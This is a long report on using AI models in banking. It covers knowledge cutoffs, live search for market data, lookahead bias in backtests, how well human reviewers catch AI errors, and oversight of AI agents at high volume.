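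A model that has reached the limit of its knowledge should decline to answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates knowledge cutoffs from how models answer questions about events in different periods. Grok 4's answers stayed accurate up to late 2024, after which its accuracy dropped and its refusals rose sharply. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past market data without a search tool. Its figures for the yield on 10-year US government bonds were off by an average of 0.06 percentage points for months before its October 2023 cutoff and 0.48 points for the 17 months after it. Unlike Grok 4, it never refused to answer about those later months.

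GPT-4o's errors were larger for share prices. Its figures for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, were off by an average of 0.61% before the cutoff and 16.87% after it. Nearly all of the later error came from figures that were too low, because the market had risen. The model declined to answer for only 62 of the 354 trading days after the cutoff.

The model was also poor at judging the age of new text. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed it front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal without their dates, its estimates were off by an average of 9.5 days for headlines from before its cutoff and 414 days for later ones. Newer models can have the same problem with text published after their own, later cutoffs. A search tool should therefore give the model each document's publication date.

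### What live search fixes

Search greatly improves models' answers to questions about current market data. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and products in August 2025. Some questions had answers that change daily, such as IBM's latest closing price, and models without search scored at or near zero on these. In a comparison of four models, search raised the score by an average of 40.8 percentage points.

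A direct connection to financial data may add nearly as much again. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.3% on its developer's website but 69.2% on Tencent's YuanBao, which gives it a financial data tool, though other differences between the two products may explain part of the gain. Some failures came from products that never used their search tool, found outdated pages or relied on the wrong source when sources conflicted. Human experts got every time-sensitive question right.

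The newest results, from October 2026, come from *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs each question with a small program that fetches the correct answer from a professional database on the day of the test. With ordinary web search, six models answered between 70.9% and 76.7% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (76.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (74.5%). *LiveSearch* excludes the types of question that every model got right in a trial run, and many of the rest concern obscure Hong Kong shares, so these models should do better on the questions that a bank's clients usually ask.

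When the models failed, they had usually run several searches and compared two or three pages, but the pages didn't match the question. For a thinly traded Hong Kong share, the latest session is the last day it traded, but models reported a later day with no trades. Some also took the two-year Chinese government bond yield from a data aggregator, which gave 1.247% instead of the official 1.2439%. The difference is trivial in a market comment, but it amounts to 31,000 yuan a year if a contract uses the yield to set the interest on 1 billion yuan.

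Live search can't settle such conflicts by itself, because both pages may be current. A firm has to decide in advance which source it trusts for each kind of figure. Undated figures are harder to deal with. A website may automatically print today's date above a table that nobody has updated since the spring, and an article from this morning may quote last month's forecast. The firm needs the date of the figure itself, which many pages leave out.

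A correct answer may still lack adequate support. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) graded both the answers and the evidence of 15 models on 123 financial research tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every requirement in 71.5% of tasks. Across all models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17.5%) lacked complete evidence. A reader can't tell whether such an answer came from a current source or an old one that happens to still be right.

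A model may answer a question correctly one day and get it wrong the next time. In the LiveSearch project, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September 2026. It got 57 right each time, but 11 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. A bank that tests its assistant once therefore can't assume that the questions the assistant answered correctly need no further checks.

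### When the model has already seen the outcome

Firms often judge a forecasting method with a backtest, which applies it to past data to see how well it would have done. Backtests can be badly misleading for language models. A model trained on text from 2025 has been trained on accounts of the 2020 markets, so when asked to forecast that year, it may partly recall what happened. Researchers call this lookahead bias.

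Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 and told it to use only information available up to the call. COVID-19, a name that didn't exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of its answers. Without the instruction, the share was 12.2%.

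An analyst would notice an anachronistic word, but the bias can be subtler. Sarkar and Vafa repeated the test with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. A pandemic, a disease outbreak or supply chains came up in 19.7% of the answers for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020. Some of the increase may reflect real concerns in late 2019. A warning about supply chains also looks like good judgement, so nobody could tell from a single answer whether the model had reasoned well or remembered later events.

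To separate skill from memory more cleanly, Sarkar and Vafa used US House elections that were too close to predict. They gave the model short biographies of the two main candidates and asked who was more likely to win. Even in races decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70–80% of the time.

The effect on a market forecast can be just as large. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's closing levels for two days and asked for the next one. It got the direction right on 80.8% of days before its cutoff but only 54.4% of later ones. Suppose a trader bets on the model's direction every day and the index always moves by 1%. If the model is right on a share p of days, the average daily gain before costs is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, in per cent. That is 0.62% a day before the cutoff and 0.09% after it, so a backtest on the earlier period would make the strategy look about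 seven times as profitable as it later was.

A firm that saw only the backtest would also misjudge how much oversight the model needs. It would expect errors in about 19% of cases, but the later rate was about 46%. It would therefore value review at less than half its true worth, and might let the model trade without approval. It might also conclude that the model beats the firm's own analysts, although the analysts had to forecast without knowing what happened next.

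The bias doesn't affect every task. A company's reported revenue for 2019 is the same whatever happened later, so a firm can fairly test whether a model extracts it correctly. But the bias can affect how a model judges the tone of an article or picks out the main risks. A model that has read about the 2008 financial crisis may class a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative.

### Why simple fixes fail

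Telling a model to ignore later events may not stop it from using them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after 2010, then asked for economic growth in each quarter. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its actual training cutoff, though there were only a handful of these.

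When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. This doesn't prove that its remaining answers didn't draw on memory, even though it looks like obedience. A poor forecast could come from a model that set its later knowledge aside or from one that imitated a less informed forecaster. The output looks the same in both cases, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from it how well the model would have forecast at the time.

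Hiding the company's identity doesn't reliably work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from earnings calls, and GPT-4o still recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It identified 66% of the calls from large companies and 31% of those from small ones. Sarkar and Vafa point out that hiding details can also remove context the forecast needs, since "slow and steady" may be good news from a manufacturer and bad news from a technology company.

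*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on statistical methods for economists, argues more optimistically that researchers can manage the problem through their choice of model and study design. The two views are compatible, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues also accept tests on data from after the model's cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further and tests models' real-time estimates of economic indicators, which no model can have memorised before their release.

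However, collecting enough new data takes time. Over 100 trading days, a model that only guesses has nearly a one in five chance of getting the direction right on at least 55 days, so a score of 55% is weak evidence of skill. By the time the firm has a few hundred days of data, the supplier may have replaced the model.

Another option is to test with a model whose training data stops before the test period. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series of models, one for every month from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that month. They have at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models banks usually buy. Testing with them can show whether a strategy would have worked with a small model, but not how well the bank's own model forecasts.

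A firm that has only past data can at least look for signs that a model has memorized past outcomes before trusting a backtest. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives a model only a company's name and a date and asks whether the share price rose. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99%, which it could hardly have worked out from the name and date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) develops a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on such memorization. Finding no signs of memorization is weaker evidence than finding some, because a different question might still reveal it.

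The firm also has to switch off live search during a backtest, or the model can look up the outcome. Filtering pages by date is less safe, because a website may have updated a page from 2019 without changing its date.

### Dates, age limits and a last check

The simplest control on commentary is to put an as-of date on every statement that can change. "The Fed's target range was 5.25–5.50% as of 17 September 2024" stays true, and a reader in October can see that she needs a newer figure. The date should be the date of the figure, not the day the model wrote the sentence. For example, commentary written on the morning of Monday 14 September 2026 should date the latest closing price of an American share Friday 11 September.

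A firm should also record more than the date readers see. For time-sensitive questions in FinFIRST, Wang and colleagues recorded the cutoff for the answer, the source's publication or filing date, the date they accessed it and the version they used. With the same record, a bank could later show that a comment was right when it was published, even if the company has since revised its figures.

Limits on source age have to vary with the type of data. Wang and colleagues followed 109 LiveSearch questions for three days, most of them about figures that can change daily. The correct answer changed at least once for 76 of them. The previous day's answer was wrong for 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third, even allowing for small differences. However, one Chinese deposit rate was still 1.30%, a figure dating from 15 January. A 30-day limit would have rejected that correct rate and accepted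 share prices that were four weeks old.

For information that changes only through announcements, a firm should check for a newer announcement rather than count the days since the last one. The limits below are illustrative.

| Information | Oldest version to accept | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Share price or bond yield in a comment | Last completed trading session | Before publication |
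| Price for a trade | Live quote | When the order goes out |
| Central bank rate | Latest decision | At the next scheduled decision |
| Inflation or unemployment | Latest official release | At the next release or revision |
| Company's profit guidance | Company's latest statement | At its next results or any profit warning |
| Annual accounts | Latest filed version | When the company files or corrects its accounts |

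Prices and rates should come from a live data feed, with the model writing only the text around them. The software can then insert each figure with its date and leave a blank if the feed fails. A failed feed can keep repeating the last price without showing an error, so the software should check the time on each quote as well as the number.

Each draft should expire at the earliest time any of its main facts could change. For example, a note on interest rates drafted on Monday 16 September 2024 should have expired on Wednesday afternoon, when the Fed was due to announce its decision. A firm can set expiry times automatically from a calendar of central bank meetings and company results. An unscheduled profit warning won't be in the calendar, so the firm still needs to check the facts again immediately before publication.

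Software can repeat every data request in seconds and hold the note back if a figure has changed. It shouldn't just replace the old figure, because the note's argument may depend on that figure. After the Fed's cut, correcting the rate would have left the comment about savers' good returns in place, and the analyst would have had to decide whether it was still true. If each conclusion were linked to the figures it relies on, she could see which sentences to reread.

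For a trade, the check has to be part of the order itself. The market can move during the several minutes an AI agent may spend reading news and comparing prices. The firm can have ordinary software fetch a new quote and cancel the order if the price has moved by more than a set amount since the agent decided. It can also use a limit order, which buys only at or below a stated price. A limit order keeps the firm from overpaying, but not from buying on news that the company has since corrected, so the software should also search for new company announcements before releasing the order.

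## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Software can check that a figure matches its source, a rule is in force and a price is current, but a person usually has to judge whether the source supports the claim. That reviewer will catch some errors, miss others and sometimes change an output that was right.

Three numbers determine whether her work reduces errors. Let e be the AI's error rate, d her detection rate and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. If she properly corrects every error she catches, the final error rate is:

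e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers the errors she introduces.

Suppose a bank's model recommends whether to close or investigate each of 1,000 money-laundering alerts, with e at 3%, d at 50% and f at 2%. The model gets 30 alerts wrong, and the reviewers catch 15 of these errors. They also override 2% of the 970 correct recommendations, which introduces about 19 new errors. The bank pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with about 34 wrong decisions instead of 30. The reviewers add more errors than they remove, even though they accept 98% of correct recommendations, because there are more than 30 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

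Review reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. In this example, d would have to be above about 65%, or f below about 1.5%. The table gives rounded results for 1,000 alerts.

| Case | AI errors | Missed | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Detection rate rises to 80% | 30 | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Wrong overrides fall to 0.5% | 30 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
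| Both improvements | 30 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| AI error rate is 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| AI error rate is 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Review can therefore become harmful when the model improves and the reviewers stay the same. If the model's error rate is 1%, the reviewers correct five errors and introduce 20. They would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors as errors became rarer.

A bank can also have a second person confirm each override. In the starting case, the reviewers override about 34 recommendations, 15 rightly and 19 wrongly. If the second person stops half of the wrong overrides and a tenth of the right ones, the bank ends up with about 26 errors and needs only 34 extra reviews.

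The formula counts all errors equally, which a bank shouldn't do. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a recommendation to close an alert wastes some of an investigator's time on an innocent customer, but if she wrongly closes an alert that the model recommended investigating, the bank may never file a suspicious activity report. It therefore makes sense to require a second signature for overrides that close an alert, but not for those that open an investigation.

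### Automation bias and undue distrust

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that looks for security flaws in software, draws on older research into two kinds of error people make when they rely on machines. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the loan officer approves the refusal of the bakery's loan. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as the supermarket's lease repayments.

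A reviewer of alert notes can spot an omission only if she already has an idea of what the note should contain. She could list the facts she needs before she reads the draft, including where the money went next. If the draft doesn't mention a used-car dealer's transfers abroad, she will see a gap when she checks it against her list. This takes longer, and a standard list covers only the omissions that somebody foresaw.

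The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A bank can make overriding an AI as quick as approving its output, though it can't easily change its staff's attitudes.

Farrell (2026) argues in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, an opinion article for accountants, that AI output "looks excellent everywhere", which makes it harder to find the areas that need scrutiny. When a junior analyst writes a note on a company whose leases she doesn't understand, her paragraph on them is often vague, so her manager knows where to ask questions. A language model's paragraph on the leases may be as polished as the rest of the note.

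The opposite of automation bias is undue distrust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. People with this aversion give advice less weight when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person. Their distrust raises f, because they override the model when it is right.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. One person can therefore have both problems, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make the first worse without solving the second. Reviewers need to know when the model tends to be wrong.

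Boredom, fatigue and heavy workloads probably lower the detection rate further. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that "glazed-eyed workers" will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms in public decisions, said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025). Good experiments on fatigue among people who review generative AI in finance are hard to find. A bank could collect its own evidence by comparing how many known errors its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

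### Experiments with scoring models

Most of the financial experiments use models that produce a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, not text. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one on discrimination in lending and hiring, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which the Centre announced in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

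The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the lending version, each received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would repay well. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

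The professionals chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, and others saw a recommendation from one of the models along with a grade for each characteristic. The bankers earned more if a borrower they chose paid back more. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's recommendations that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians, so some of the model's bias passed into their decisions. But they didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned significantly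 more by always following the recommendation.

The loans were small and artificial, and choosing between two people is different from approving a proposed refusal, so a bank couldn't use the experiment to estimate d or f. The experiment is stronger evidence that a warning and a chance to override are not enough to protect applicants.

*Machine + Man* (2019), by Costello, Down and Mehta, reports an experiment with 428 real lenders. They were suppliers that let business customers pay later, and all used credit scores and recommended credit limits from the company Credit2B. The researchers randomly gave half of them a slider for adjusting these to reflect their own expertise and private information. The slider led lenders to depart further from the recommended limits, with an increase 18% larger than in the group without it.

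Overall, the lenders with the slider did better on later payments and credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where lenders faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, although their sales also grew more. The model predicted only late payment, while some lenders seem to have accepted more risk to win business.

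The experiment was fairly short and covered only trade credit, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, its design is closer than most to the choice a bank really faces, because it compared the same model with more and with less human discretion.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, which are the loans a bank is most likely to send to a person. This suggests that an officer who overrides the model on a difficult loan may make the decision worse, although the experiment compared human with automated underwriting and didn't measure how well people review a model's proposals.

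An experiment with 170 senior staff at the Big Four accounting firms examined undue distrust of AI. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the paper, describes the set-up. The auditors read about a fictional bank that had set aside too little for bad loans, which might have overstated its earnings by $28 million. The evidence was identical except that it came from either the audit firm's human specialists or its AI system. The bank's managers defended their estimate, which they had based on either detailed market data or the judgement of loan officers.

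When the managers relied on market data, auditors with evidence from human specialists proposed an average correction of $19.8 million, compared with $11.2 million for those with evidence from the AI. When the managers relied on their staff's judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. *Man Versus Machine* (2022), the published version by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, also found that the auditors discounted the AI more when the client's inputs looked objective. A reviewer may therefore dismiss a correct warning from an AI because the evidence against it looks objective.

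The averages make the size of this effect look more certain than it is. When the researchers added back 29 people they had excluded for misremembering basic facts of the case, the difference between the two situations was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the auditors had used AI on an audit, so people who work with it every day may react differently.

The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers at companies that used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the recommendation came from an AI system rather than a person. A follow-up by Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that auditors' reliance on AI depended partly on how their firm described the system's ability to adapt, according to Gies College of Business (2025). A bank's training materials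 could therefore change how often its reviewers override a model, even if the model stays the same.

In a newer experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave about 1,300 teachers student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, labelled as set by either an AI or another teacher. It then measured how unfair the mark still was after each teacher had revised it. The Educator reported that for harsh scores, the remaining error was 22% larger with an AI label than with a teacher label, but that the label made no significant difference for lenient scores. If loan officers react the same way, an AI label would mainly leave more wrong refusals uncorrected, and those are the errors that hurt applicants most.

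### Experiments with generated text

Reviewing text differs from reviewing a score, which a reviewer either accepts or changes. A four-page memo can contain several errors and omissions, and a reviewer can correct one and miss the rest. There is also less evidence on how well reviewers catch errors in text.

The consulting firm Accenture and MIT ran the experiment closest to ordinary office work, in which 140 Accenture research professionals used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries. One group saw text with correct passages, possible errors and omissions highlighted; a second saw only the possible errors and omissions highlighted; and a third saw plain text. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that the heaviest highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Highlighting only errors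 and omissions gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and his article gives no detection rates. The highlighting also came from a hypothetical tool. A real tool would have to find the errors first, and reviewers might neglect any it missed. The three groups didn't differ in how aware they felt of the types of error to look for, which may be the most useful result. People who had missed more errors didn't know it, so a bank can't learn its detection rate by asking its reviewers.

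Participants in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had relevant backgrounds and knew the experiment was about errors, but they still missed some in a chatbot's answers. They trusted answers more when they were fluent, long and human-sounding. Bank staff who read such answers between other tasks may well do worse.

Medicine has better trials of experts working with language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

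If analysts with AI do better than analysts without it, the firm has a reason to provide the tool. But to find out whether the analysts' review adds anything, the firm has to compare their final versions with the AI's unreviewed drafts. Firms that report time saved or better memos have usually made only the first comparison.

Evidence from real financial firms comes mostly from surveys. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reported on a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams. Of the respondents, 62% believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. A long check evidently doesn't guarantee that a document is free of errors. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident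 in their work, but only 29% of more senior staff.

*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than a quarter of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or outside audiences. Neither survey gives the number of documents the firms sent out, so a firm with one error in 10,000 documents counts the same as a firm with hundreds. The surveys show that errors get past reviewers, but not what share of them do.

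### Green's critique and the case for review

A rule requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often miss errors and introduce new ones. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight required of them. According to Green, people generally can't, because they follow bad advice, miss what the system misses and often make decisions worse when they override it.

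The policies then create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an algorithm that is too flawed to use alone by promising that a person will check it. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and its supplier can blame the frontline worker who approved the result, even though she had little chance of catching the error. A bank could likewise give its loan officer four minutes for each file, tell its regulator that a human makes every decision, and discipline the officer when she misses the duplicate loan.

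Oxford Law Blogs (2026) raises a similar concern about Britain's new rules on automated decisions. Because the law doesn't define meaningful human involvement, firms have an incentive to introduce token oversight as a "procedural shield" against accountability.

Green wants to shift the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then examine that justification. A bank has no such public process, but its risk committee could ask for the same evidence, and a supervisor could ask to see it.

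The main counterargument is that a reviewer can have information that the model lacks. A loan officer may have visited the bakery, or may learn in a short phone call that it has only one loan. HIIG, a German research institute, makes this argument in a study of credit lending and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

Evidence from a Chinese lender supports this reply, with conditions. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied loans to small businesses. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research, people made the lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI then made them alone, and since mid-2023 officers have made them using AI recommendations. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, such as impressions of the borrower that don't fit into a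 database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

This fits the results for trade credit, where discretion helped only with companies that had little public data available. It may also explain why humans did poorly on complex car loans. A complex loan gives an underwriter more room for judgement, but not necessarily any information that the algorithm lacks.

The reply therefore narrows Green's argument without refuting it. An officer who sees only the model's summary has less information than the model had, so her overrides are mostly guesses. The same is true of a reviewer who checks generated text without opening the original document. A bank that wants human review to count as a safeguard should be able to name the extra information its reviewers have, and then test whether they use it.

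### Why the override rate is not enough

Banks often start with the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, because their systems already record it. The rate equals e × d + (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. The rate can therefore be the same whether reviewers catch most of a small number of errors or miss most of a large number.

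Suppose two banks each review 1,000 AI decisions and override ten. At the first bank, the model makes ten errors. Its reviewers catch nine and wrongly override one correct decision, which leaves two wrong final decisions. At the second bank, the model makes 100 errors and the reviewers catch ten, which leaves 90. Both banks have an override rate of 1%, even though the first has a good model and careful reviewers and the second has a poor model and reviewers who approve almost everything.

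A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 3% to 1% after a supplier updates its model, the model may have improved or the staff may have grown used to it.

### Tests and incentives

Human review is expensive enough to be worth testing. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The letter argues that a bank should ask what risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does.

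The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. The bank takes completed cases that experts have verified, changes some of them and mixes them all into the reviewers' normal work. The errors should resemble the model's real ones, including a duplicate debt, an outdated rule and a missing transfer. Software has to stop each planted case before it affects a customer. Staff should know about the programme but not which cases are planted, and the bank should plant few enough that reviewers don't become more alert than usual.

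Small tests can give misleading detection rates. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. In the alert example, where review reduces errors only if the detection rate is above 65%, the bank still wouldn't know whether its reviewers were helping. The test also has to include verified correct cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. Since f, the share of correct cases that reviewers wrongly reject, may be only 1% or 2%, measuring it takes at least several hundred correct cases.

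A second measure is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. A bank could try it on a random half of its cases and compare the final decisions with verified answers.

Recording the first judgement also separates the two biases. A reviewer who changes a correct answer to match a wrong recommendation has shown automation bias, while one who keeps a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation has shown undue distrust. The first reviewer may need more time with the documents, and the second may need to see how often the model is right about that kind of case.

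Showing sources helps reviewers if it makes checking the answer easier than redoing the task. Explanations that don't make checking easier can increase over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. *AI Consilium* cites a medical case where a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Both findings support giving reviewers links to the accounts rather than the model's stated reasons.

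The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in decisions based on a credit-scoring algorithm. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. The participants weren't trained reviewers, but the bakery's duplicate loan is a wrong input, so a bank should test its review screen with that kind of error before assuming that more information will help.

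Tracking overrides is useful when the bank also tracks the outcomes. If an officer overrides the AI's refusal of a loan, the bank will eventually learn whether the borrower repaid. If she overrides an approval, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so her unnecessary refusals can go unnoticed for years. A second expert can judge a sample of those refusals without knowing what the AI or the officer decided. The bank should also compare overrides across groups of applicants, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

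Finally, a bank can reward good review, but a bonus for good outcomes is not enough. The lending professionals in that experiment had a financial reason to choose well and still did no better with AI than without it. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for feedback on whether their decisions were right and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Planted cases can provide that feedback quickly, whereas a bad loan may take years to default.

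The scoring has to reflect both kinds of mistake. Only rewarding reviewers for catching errors would encourage them to reject too much, and only penalizing them for wrong overrides would encourage them to approve everything. If the bank decides that missing an error is five times as bad as overriding a correct output, a reviewer should override when she thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the AI is wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should override only when she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right.

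## Oversight when people cannot review every output

Even a bank that trains its reviewers, tests them with planted errors and rewards good judgement can have far too few of them. If its AI agents close 10,000 money-laundering alerts a day, reviewing each file for four minutes would take 667 hours a day. That would require 111 people, since each has about six hours a day for files after breaks, meetings and training. Four minutes is long enough to read the agent's note but not the transactions behind it. Checking every file for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, or 833 people, and cost $300,000 a day at $60 an hour.

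A very large bank could perhaps hire 111 people, but few banks would hire 833 to repeat the work they bought the agents to do. For some decisions, hiring more people wouldn't help. A bank that screens instant payments has only seconds for each one, which is too little time for a person to open a file, read it and decide.

Agents further increase the number of decisions to review, because closing one alert may involve a dozen smaller decisions about which accounts to search, which transfers to compare and when to stop looking. At that rate, ten thousand alerts involve 120,000 smaller decisions, and someone who reads only the final notes sees none of them. The Financial Stability Board sensibly suggested in its June 2026 draft that monitoring an agent may have to cover its specific actions and their consequences as well as its output, though this gives the bank even more to check.

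### The dispute over reviewing every decision

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was slowing firms' adoption of AI: one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. Participants felt that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several also thought that firms couldn't go on validating models by the traditional method of understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what the whole system does. These firms pay the reviewers, so they have an interest in needing fewer of them, but their point holds for high-volume work, where there are too many outputs for people to review each one.

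Some participants asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice they had seen. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives such examples from its supervision and its testing schemes for firms.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium returned to the question in June 2026. According to the minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that it "may not be practical in all contexts". As an alternative, they suggested more testing, including wargaming, in which people work through what could go wrong and how the system responds to unfamiliar data. A wargame can show how the alert agents would handle a new kind of fraud, but not whether they were right to close a particular file. Another group at the same meeting included human review among the features that can make generative AI more explainable and transparent, so the consortium had not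 abandoned it.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB called human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before generative AI. In the alert example, one senior manager would answer for the suspicious customers the bank misses, whether an agent or an investigator closed the file. This makes it clear who is responsible for a failure but doesn't help anyone find one. A manager whose staff never reopen a file doesn't know how often the agents are wrong.

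Lawmakers and supervisors, however, have kept individual review for many high-stakes decisions. Hong Kong's SFC expects a person to check AI-generated research before clients receive it. European and British data protection law generally lets a customer ask for human intervention after an automatic refusal. In Britain, a money laundering reporting officer still decides whether to file each suspicious activity report. Albu (2026) reported in November, in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, that the FCA's main concern is AI agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

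Most of these duties apply to far fewer cases than the AI handles, so high volume conflicts with them less than it seems to. If a lender automatically refuses 3,000 people a day and 2% of them ask for a human to review the decision, its staff must reopen 60 files a day. At half an hour per file, that is 30 hours of work, enough for five reviewers working six hours each. The reporting officer likewise sees only the cases that someone has escalated.

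Wrongly closed alerts are harder to catch, because the customer won't complain and the file never reaches the reporting officer. To catch them, the bank depends on substitutes for full review, and each misses different errors.

### Random samples

The simplest substitute for full review is to check a random sample. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. These odds are nearly the same whether the system produced 10,000 outputs or a million.

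On average, though, the sample contains only three errors. With 10,000 alerts a day, the other 97 wrong closures are in files nobody opens. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors she sees, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78%, and the bank needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

Those three errors are most useful if they share a cause, because the bank can then search for other errors with that cause. If they are unrelated, the reviewer corrects three files and learns only the approximate error rate.

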